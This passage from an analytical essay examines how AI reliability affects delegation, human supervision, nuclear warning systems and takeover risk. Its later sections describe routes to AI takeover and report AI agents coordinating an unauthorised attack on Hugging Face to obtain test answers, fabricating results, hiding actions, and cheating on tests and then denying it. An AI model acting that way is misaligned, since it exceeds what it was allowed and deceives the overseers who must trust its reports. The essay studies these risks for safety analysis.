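The department wanted the restriction removed even though Anthropic considered Claude unfit for the purpose. This suggests that an organisation may want the freedom to delegate to a system before it is reliable. It doesn't prove that the department intended to use Claude in such weapons. Amodei also said that, as far as he knew, the two restrictions hadn't slowed the military's adoption of Anthropic's models.

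Congress is considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one set in July. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill. LawAI, which analyses AI law, notes that the drafts for 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy and how the military buys AI.

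### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. This is the main international commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, and it makes no exception for reliable AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step but say much work remains. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that countries must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

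Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is a fairly low priority for the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. But AI can influence a decision to launch without having authority over it. Isabelle Williams observes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support around nuclear forces. She doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on an AI system's assessment, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need it to keep up.

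*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could make warnings of a nuclear attack more reliable. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of past launches, or detect faulty sensors. But Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a real threat.

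A hypothetical example shows how greater trust could offset the benefit of fewer false alarms. Suppose real attacks come once every 1,000 years on average, and a warning system detects all of them but also gives one false alarm a year. Only 0.1% of its alarms are real, so officials have good reason to doubt any alarm. If engineers then cut false alarms to one every 100 years, about 9% of alarms are real, 91 times the previous share.

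If false alarms became 100 times rarer but officials became 91 times as likely to launch in response to an alarm, mistaken launches would fall by only about 9%. If officials became more than 100 times as likely to launch, mistaken launches would become more common. Officials would keep nearly all of the benefit of rarer false alarms if they demanded independent confirmation every time, however good the system's record.

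Governments may also automate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if a machine will carry it out and the leader can't call it off. A government that wanted this advantage might automate a launch system it knew was imperfect.

### Cheaper, faster and good enough

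People also delegate to AI because it is fast. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence.

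Businesses mostly want AI agents to save time and labour. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners with deployed agents and found that 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on a task, while only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Teams they interviewed said that running even the most powerful models cost a negligible amount compared with paying experts. A company may also feel that it has to use agents if its rivals are saving money this way.

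A company can sensibly delegate to an agent that makes more mistakes than its staff. Suppose that a person costs $10 per task and fails 1% of the time, while an agent costs $0.50 and fails 5% of the time. The agent is the cheaper choice as long as the cost of a failure is below

money saved per task ÷ extra failure rate = $9.50 ÷ 0.04 = about $240.

Making the agent almost free would raise this limit only to $250. Cutting its failure rate to 2% would raise the limit to $950, and cutting it to 1.1% would raise it to $9,500. At 1%, the agent would be as reliable as a person, and there would be no limit. In this example, the saving on wages explains why the company delegates tasks where mistakes are cheap, but reliability determines how costly a mistake it is willing to risk. The company would delegate too much if other people bore part of the cost of the agent's mistakes.

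A count of delegated tasks might not show this change. A tenfold improvement in reliability might add few new tasks, giving a small *ε*, but still move agents into much riskier jobs.

### How to find the cause

The existing data can't separate these explanations. Experienced users differ from new ones, new models often come with changes in price or design, and companies that restrict unreliable agents may have other reasons for doing so. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

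A developer could learn much more from a randomised experiment that gives some users a more reliable model at the same price and speed, with the same default settings. Other groups would keep the old model but get a lower price, or a default that asks for fewer approvals. Another group would keep the old model and see an accurate record of its successes and failures, to test whether people respond to reliability itself or to what they know about it.

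The experiment should run for months, since trust may build slowly. It should measure how many tasks people delegate, how many actions they let the agent take without approval, what the agent can access and how hard its worst possible mistake would be to undo. If the new model failed half as often and users gave it 1.4 times as many tasks, *ε* would be about 0.5, and total failures would fall by 30%. If users also gave it access to customers' bank accounts, the 30% drop could be misleading, because a single failure could do more harm.

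Such an experiment would mostly show how programmers behave when mistakes do relatively little harm. Nobody can ethically run it on a country's nuclear forces. Researchers could instead run war games in which officers receive warnings from systems with different error records, but the officers may act differently when they know the missiles aren't real.

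## Do human supervisors still catch errors once errors are rare?

People who delegate work to an AI system often have someone check what it does. An attentive supervisor can stop a mistake before it causes harm, so the benefit of a more reliable system depends partly on whether its supervisor keeps paying attention. Psychologists studied how well supervisors stay attentive in control rooms and cockpits decades before language models existed.

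*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators won't monitor it well if it has worked for a long time.

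*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Automation complacency means checking a system too little, as when a programmer approves an agent's command without reading it. It occurs when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. Automation bias means following a system's advice when it is wrong, as when a doctor sees nothing unusual on a scan but reports a tumour because the software marked one.

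Checking less can be sensible as failures become rarer. Suppose a check costs $2 of a supervisor's time and catches 80% of failures, and the average failure costs $500. If the system fails 1% of the time, each check prevents $4 of harm on average. If it fails 0.1% of the time, each check prevents only 40 cents, which is less than the check costs. Checking would still be worthwhile for any task where a failure costs more than $2,500. The danger is that supervisors stop checking those tasks too, because they can't tell which ones they are or because somebody else would bear the loss.

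### Better advice, less effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice for recruiters who get advice from AI. A recruiter can accept the advice or make the effort to learn for certain whether a candidate is good. Recruiters are always right when the AI is useless, because they always make the effort, and when it is perfect, because they can accept its advice without checking. Between these extremes, they sometimes accept wrong advice, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

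He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

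| Accuracy of the AI | Advice followed | Time per application | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The 85% accurate system made 40% fewer mistakes than the 75% accurate one, but the recruiters who used it did no better than those who used the less accurate system. They also spent about a third less time on each application. Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can make people's decisions worse, but the one-point difference in the recruiters' accuracy could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger, but only borderline significant, on a graded measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account.

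Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, the instructions described the better system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", and this wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the numbers did.

Collins also notes that the system that was 85% accurate would have done much better alone. The recruiters using it were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 15% for the system, so they must have overruled correct advice on at least a tenth of the applications. Complacency can't explain this, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time. In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, but recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the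 time.

### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested automation bias more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
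|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results don't show how often they would have made the same mistakes without one.

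*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

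Doctors who use language models sometimes fail to use good advice and sometimes follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors with access missed most of the improvement it could have given them. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

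Supervisors of coding agents may have a similar problem. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, human reviewers caught fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did.

People and AI can nonetheless work well together. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 74% without it. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and didn't increase false alarms. The AI's benefit evidently outweighed any automation bias.

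### Losing the skill to judge

Someone who rarely does a job may become worse at judging whether a machine has done it properly. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who only monitors a plant gradually becomes an inexperienced one. That operator must still take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job requires the most skill. She also worried that automated plants were relying on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

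Operators also need to know what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge observed that manual plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to respond suddenly to an AI agent's mistake has no such preparation.

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports her concern. The experiments compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that choose and carry out actions. More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over. This trade-off was much stronger in experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected actions. AI agents do both, so their supervisors may be especially likely to struggle when an agent fails.

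However, most participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with complex systems at work. The experiments also varied how much the automation did rather than how often it failed.

Colonoscopy provides evidence from real workplaces, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' performance without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The result suggests a loss of skill, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

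*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
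|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were neither better nor worse after using AI than before. Three of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the results for this group are less certain.

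The two studies are hard to reconcile. Budzyń and colleagues reported a 27% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the Norwegian doctors as a whole, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 18% reduction to an 11% increase, which excludes a drop as large as 27%. But the Norwegian study ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors may miss first as their skill declines.

AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In all these cases the doctors still operated the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, so they got much more practice than someone who only approves an agent's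 finished work.

### The break-even point

A less attentive supervisor may still let fewer failures through if the system fails less often. If the number of tasks stays the same, more failures get through after a tenfold cut in the failure rate only if the share the supervisor misses rises more than tenfold. That share can't exceed 100%, so the supervisor must have missed less than 10% of failures before the cut. The table shows the worst case, in which the supervisor stops checking after the tenfold cut.

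| Share missed before | Change in failures that get through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% fewer |
| 20% | 50% fewer |
| 10% | No change |
| 2% | Five times as many |

Complacency can therefore outweigh a large gain in reliability only where supervision was very good to begin with. Supervision might be that good in a nuclear plant or an airliner, but it is less likely to be when an office worker skims an agent's emails.

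None of the measured effects is close to tenfold. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave wrong ratings four times as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right, and very experienced ones about three times as often. These figures probably overstate the effect of wrong advice, since correct suggestions would have made the radiologists more accurate than usual. In the aneurysm study, false AI findings roughly doubled the share of scans that inexperienced readers wrongly considered suspicious.

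But these studies measured how people respond to wrong advice, not how their checking changes as a system improves. Dell'Acqua did vary the AI's accuracy, and the recruiters' behaviour cancelled out the benefit of a 40% reduction in its mistakes. It isn't clear whether the same would happen with a tenfold reduction.

Experiments also tend to make errors or diseases far more common than they are in practice. In Dratsch and colleagues' main test, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer to study how a high rate of cancer affects radiologists. By comparison, the standard procedure in the Swedish trial found cancer in 5 women per 1,000.

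Testing people on much rarer errors would take a long time. If an agent makes one error in 10,000 tasks and a supervisor checks 200 tasks a day, an error will appear about once every 50 working days. Observing one supervisor's response to 30 natural errors would take more than six years.

### Rare errors that do severe harm

The break-even calculation treats all failures alike, but a supervisor's attention probably depends on the errors they see most often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors in a million tasks, ten of them severe, and its supervisor misses 10% of the severe errors and 10% of the others. On average, 100 errors get through, one of them severe.

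The developer then eliminates 900 of the ordinary errors but none of the severe ones. The supervisor, who now rarely sees a mistake, starts to miss half of those that remain. The number of errors that get through falls from 100 to 50, but the number of severe ones among them rises from one to five.

This pattern is plausible because severe errors may come from unusual situations, of which developers have few examples, or from deliberate attacks. Ordinary errors also give supervisors practice and remind them that the system can fail. If the developer had reduced severe errors tenfold as well, the number that got through would also have halved.

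Automation can also hide a serious failure while it develops. In Bainbridge's example, a control system keeps correcting for a fault, so operators see nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI agent that works around a broken tool without reporting it could hide a problem in a similar way.

However, people may recognise severe errors more easily or check more carefully when the stakes are high, much as Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual requests. But this helps only if people can see the danger in advance. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database without asking him first, and he would surely have stopped it if it had asked.

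### Keeping supervisors alert

The simplest remedy is to have people keep doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people monitor machines, treats occasional returns to manual control as a well-established way to prevent complacency. A company could have its programmers write some code without an AI agent. This takes more time, and it may not be safe if the AI does the job much better than people do.

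Training that teaches people about AI has a weaker record. The doctors in Sánchez's review had learned about AI and still followed bad advice. Simulator practice can preserve manual skills and expose people to rare emergencies, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. She thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of failures at work.

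Another approach is to make supervisors commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends that doctors form hypotheses first and then investigate any disagreement, though he presents this as an idea that researchers haven't shown to improve patients' outcomes. Answering first should reduce automation bias, since the AI can't influence an answer already given. But it loses most of the time AI saves, so it is best suited to a few important decisions.

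Managers can also plant errors to see whether supervisors notice them. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Managers might avoid losing operators' trust by planting few errors and revealing each one straight afterwards.

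Planting errors would also let managers estimate the share that supervisors miss, which is otherwise very hard to measure. If managers plant two errors among the 200 tasks a supervisor checks each day, they have about 40 results after a month. If the supervisor misses ten of them, the share missed is probably between about 12% and 38%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of errors that managers thought to plant. Managers would also have to make sure a planted error couldn't do damage if it got through.

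Dratsch told the RSNA, a society of radiologists, that it could help to show the probability of each AI output, explain how the system reasons and make users feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test these measures. Accountability may not be enough, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters did no better with the more accurate of the two imperfect systems, even though they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. According to a NASA presentation, making automation more transparent can help people handle its failures without losing its benefits.

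A system's probabilities help supervisors only if it is less confident when it is wrong. If an agent makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks and eight of them are among the 100 tasks it is least confident about, a supervisor who checks those 100 will see an error in 8% of them instead of 1%. That makes checking more worthwhile and easier to keep up. But if the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the supervisor will see only one error on average and may wrongly assume that the other 900 tasks are safe.

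A second AI can check every task without getting bored. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The radiologists did far worse with wrong suggestions, although the tasks are very different. The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they may miss the same errors as the agent they check. A human who looks only at what the reviewer flags won't see those errors either, so someone should also examine a random sample of the work it approved.

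### When to remove the supervisor

A supervisor can turn correct decisions into wrong ones as well as catching errors. If overruling correct work always produces a mistake, supervision reduces the total number of mistakes only when

*f* × *d* > (1 − *f*) × *w*,

where *f* is the system's failure rate, *d* is the share of failures that the supervisor catches and *w* is the share of correct work that the supervisor wrongly overrules. Suppose that *d* is 80% and *w* is 2%. A system that fails 1% of the time makes ten mistakes in 1,000 tasks on its own. The supervisor catches eight of them but adds about 20 new ones, for a total of 22.

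As the system improves, supervisors have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule a correct decision. Collins therefore wants to remove people from simple prediction tasks like judging job applications, and Dell'Acqua's results support him. The GPT-4 trial offers similar evidence for diagnosis, but its doctors worked on written cases, so a hospital would need evidence from real patients before letting a model diagnose without a doctor.

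The calculation changes if the supervisor can only stop an action and a mistaken refusal does little harm. Suppose one action in 100,000 would cause $10 million of damage, and the supervisor stops half of these actions. That prevents an average of $50 of damage per action. If the supervisor also wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, at a cost of $10 each, those mistakes cost only 20 cents per action. Even an inattentive supervisor is then worth keeping, and the gap between the harm prevented and the harm of a mistaken refusal is much larger for a nuclear launch.

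An inattentive supervisor can do harm by making other people feel safe. A company might let an agent change its live database because an employee approves each command, even though the employee no longer reads them. The company would be safer if it dropped the approvals and restricted the agent's access. Dropping the approvals without adding another safeguard would remove whatever protection the employee still provided.

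Some failures happen too fast for any human supervisor to stop. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, engineers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

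## Does unreliability protect us from AI systems with the wrong goals?

An AI agent's mistakes usually harm the people it works for. But if the agent is misaligned, its mistakes might protect them, because a plan to harm people can go wrong like any other plan.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) thinks unreliability does protect us from AI systems with the wrong goals, at least for now. He considers four routes by which AI systems could take over. In Capture, officials come to find AI systems indispensable, and the systems keep up an effective strategy despite setbacks and opposition. In the Underground, an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. The Turn requires a long period of good behaviour, followed by robots that can operate without human supply chains. In the Cold War, AI systems compromise every computer on Earth at once.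 All four require AI systems reliable enough to carry them out, and Skorburg argues that today's aren't.

AI is advancing fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A takeover would also have to succeed in politics and large organisations, where progress has been much slower. Skorburg therefore considers human extinction very unlikely, but he thinks a recoverable catastrophe is likely, perhaps caused by AI-assisted cyberattacks or by unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure.

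### A protection that could vanish quickly

Suppose that a takeover needs 1,000 steps and that one wrong step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing the plan. At 99.9% per step, its chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. Because such small gains in reliability can raise the chance of success so much, a long record of failed plans wouldn't prove that the danger was still far off. The real change would probably be less abrupt, because an AI could repair some of its mistakes and people who noticed the plan would make the later steps harder.

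How long the protection lasts depends on how quickly AI becomes reliable. In *AI's Reliability Gap*, the writer Nathan Witkin (2026) expects AI to remain unreliable well into the future. In June he collected ten recent benchmarks on which the best models did badly at realistic work. On TaxBench, which uses real clients' tax questions, the best model succeeded on 78% of single tries, but when it tried the same task five times, it succeeded every time in only 29% of cases. On a test of customer service for a financial company, the best model succeeded on 37% of single tries and on all four repeated tries in 21% of cases.

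These two results reflect different kinds of unreliability. A model with a 78% chance of success on every tax task would succeed five times in a row 29% of the time (0.78⁵), which is the rate TaxBench found. The model it tested can apparently do almost all the tasks, but not dependably. On the customer service test, a 37% chance on every task would produce four successes in a row only 2% of the time (0.37⁴), far below the actual 21%. That model must have done some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time.

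In another of Witkin's examples, which is directly relevant to long plans, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 15% as the material it had to keep track of grew from 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to 256,000.

Witkin gives several reasons to expect slow progress. Benchmark scores rise roughly in a straight line while the computing power behind them grows exponentially. By his estimate, effective computing power has grown about 10,000 times since 2022, and he doubts that investors and electricity suppliers can sustain this growth. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, but much office work has no single right answer. Businesses also keep changing, so expensive training on today's tasks may soon be out of date. If models can't replace office workers, he argues, they certainly can't carry out the thousands or millions of precise steps that a takeover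 would need. He admits that nobody can forecast this with much confidence.

Results published since June partly support Witkin. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the employee standard on any task. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose sixteenfold in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with his view that models improve slowly at realistic work. The reason he considered most important has also weakened. After the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he thought such restrictions might keep later models from the public, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

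Witkin is largely right about the present, but his forecast could prove wrong within a few years. If METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete also holds at high success rates, then in about two to three years models will complete day-long tasks 99% of the time.

### Many attempts, one success

An AI that can keep trying doesn't need to be reliable to succeed. With five tries at a typical TaxBench task, the best model's chance of at least one success would be 99.95%. If 100,000 copies of an AI each independently tried the plan with a one in 23,000 chance, the chance of at least one success would be 99%. But copies of the same model often fail in the same way, and people would probably react long before the last attempt.

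Copies can also work together, so one agent's mistake doesn't end the plan. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to find answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the incident, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The blogger thezvi (2026) summarises METR and Redwood's findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Each attacker set aside a separate task to take part, and together they created their own hierarchy and rules for cooperating. They reached the files they were after, and had mostly stopped by the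 time anyone shut them out.

The attack is strong evidence that unreliable agents can carry out a harmful plan over several days. It is weaker evidence that they could carry out a takeover, because an agent can easily tell whether a hack has succeeded, and these agents were trying to get test answers rather than lasting power. Skorburg's argument, which he published three months later, is compatible with attacks like this one.

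Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a much larger attack could be close. He wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). That would resemble Skorburg's Cold War route, which may need less political skill than the other three routes.

### Do failures serve as warnings?

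Failed attempts protect people for longer if they prompt someone to prevent the next one. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop all later ones. If the attempts continue until one of these things happens, then

chance of eventual success = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Eventual success if people act on 1% of failures | Eventual success if people act on 50% of failures |
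|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 18% |

If people ignore nearly every failure, an AI that fails 99% of the time still has an even chance of succeeding eventually. If they act on half of the failures, its chance is 2%. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly by giving them opportunities to respond, and the benefit depends on whether they do.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, restricted internet access and added safeguards. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that one big incident was enough to make companies watch their agents, even without a law requiring it, and that this is why there hasn't been another. That may be true, but only four months have passed. An OpenAI research model also gained limited internet access in September, after the company had tightened its controls.

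Smaller failures seem to have had less effect. In May, METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. Companies may have fixed many of these problems, but the attack on Hugging Face still happened two months later.

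People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). More reliable AI could make her right, because if an agent becomes more competent while its goals stay wrong, people will see fewer clumsy failures before a serious one.

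A warning from an AI accident might lead governments to ban the most dangerous systems. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a ban one of four main ways humanity could survive powerful AI. They suggest that people who favour this approach should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for a ban on stronger systems. But they think a ban would be hard to achieve, because people would have to agree that AI threatens their survival, and every country would have to give up the benefits of advanced AI and trust its rivals to do the same.

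So far, the clearest responses to the attack have come from companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better security could even make the warnings less useful, if it stops the visible misbehaviour and developers conclude that the agents' goals have improved.

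Warnings are valuable, but they are still a poor reason to leave deployed AI unreliable. The UK institute found cheating in a test, where it did no harm. Developers can run many such tests and publish the failures without waiting for an agent to attack another company.

### Scattered mistakes or a steady aim

Whether unreliability offers any protection also depends on how AI fails. An agent that makes different mistakes each time will have trouble carrying out a long plan, while an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal may succeed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two using a standard formula from statistics:

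error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose someone asks an agent to keep a room at 20°C. If it always sets the heating to 23°C, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it sets 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half, its error is also 9, but all from variance, since the average setting is correct. If it alternates between 21°C and 25°C, its average setting is 23°C. Its squared bias is then 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13, so its error-incoherence is 4 ÷ 13, or 31%.

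Hägele and colleagues measured what share of errors came from variance in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models. They gave the models science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The share was larger when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

The researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual for that question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were more scattered in the group with more reasoning. So the link between longer reasoning and more scattered errors wasn't only because hard questions take longer.

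Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

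Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports Skorburg, but the models they tested are now far behind the best, and most of the tasks had a known right answer, so the study measured mistakes more than goals. They also warn that steady error could dominate if developers train models on badly chosen rewards, a problem they believe their own tasks mostly avoided.

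Reliability work can also change the mix of bias and variance in an agent's errors. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. If four copies of the agent that alternates between 21°C and 25°C chose independently and someone averaged their settings, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the total error from 13 to 10. But the result would also stay closer to 23°C, which is the wrong temperature. Reliability work could likewise make a misaligned agent less prone to accidents but better at pursuing its own goal.

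Tests of cheating show what can happen when the reward is badly chosen. Rigging work to pass a test isn't a random mistake, because it gets the agent what the test rewards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan ran each variant five times and counted agents as cheating if they tampered with the scoring, crossed a boundary, or reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal.

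| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two of the strongest models had some of the lowest cheating rates, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But the companies train their models differently, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gap is due to capability.

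An average rate also doesn't show how consistently a model cheats. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8.0% if it cheated on 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated on every run in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, its behaviour in each scenario would be perfectly consistent, and anyone who recreated one of the two scenarios could expect it to cheat.

Other evidence suggests that cheating can become a habit. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. After agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty shared record. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record. Scattered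 misbehaviour by a few agents may therefore turn into consistent misbehaviour by many. This seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack, where over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part.

### Harm without a takeover

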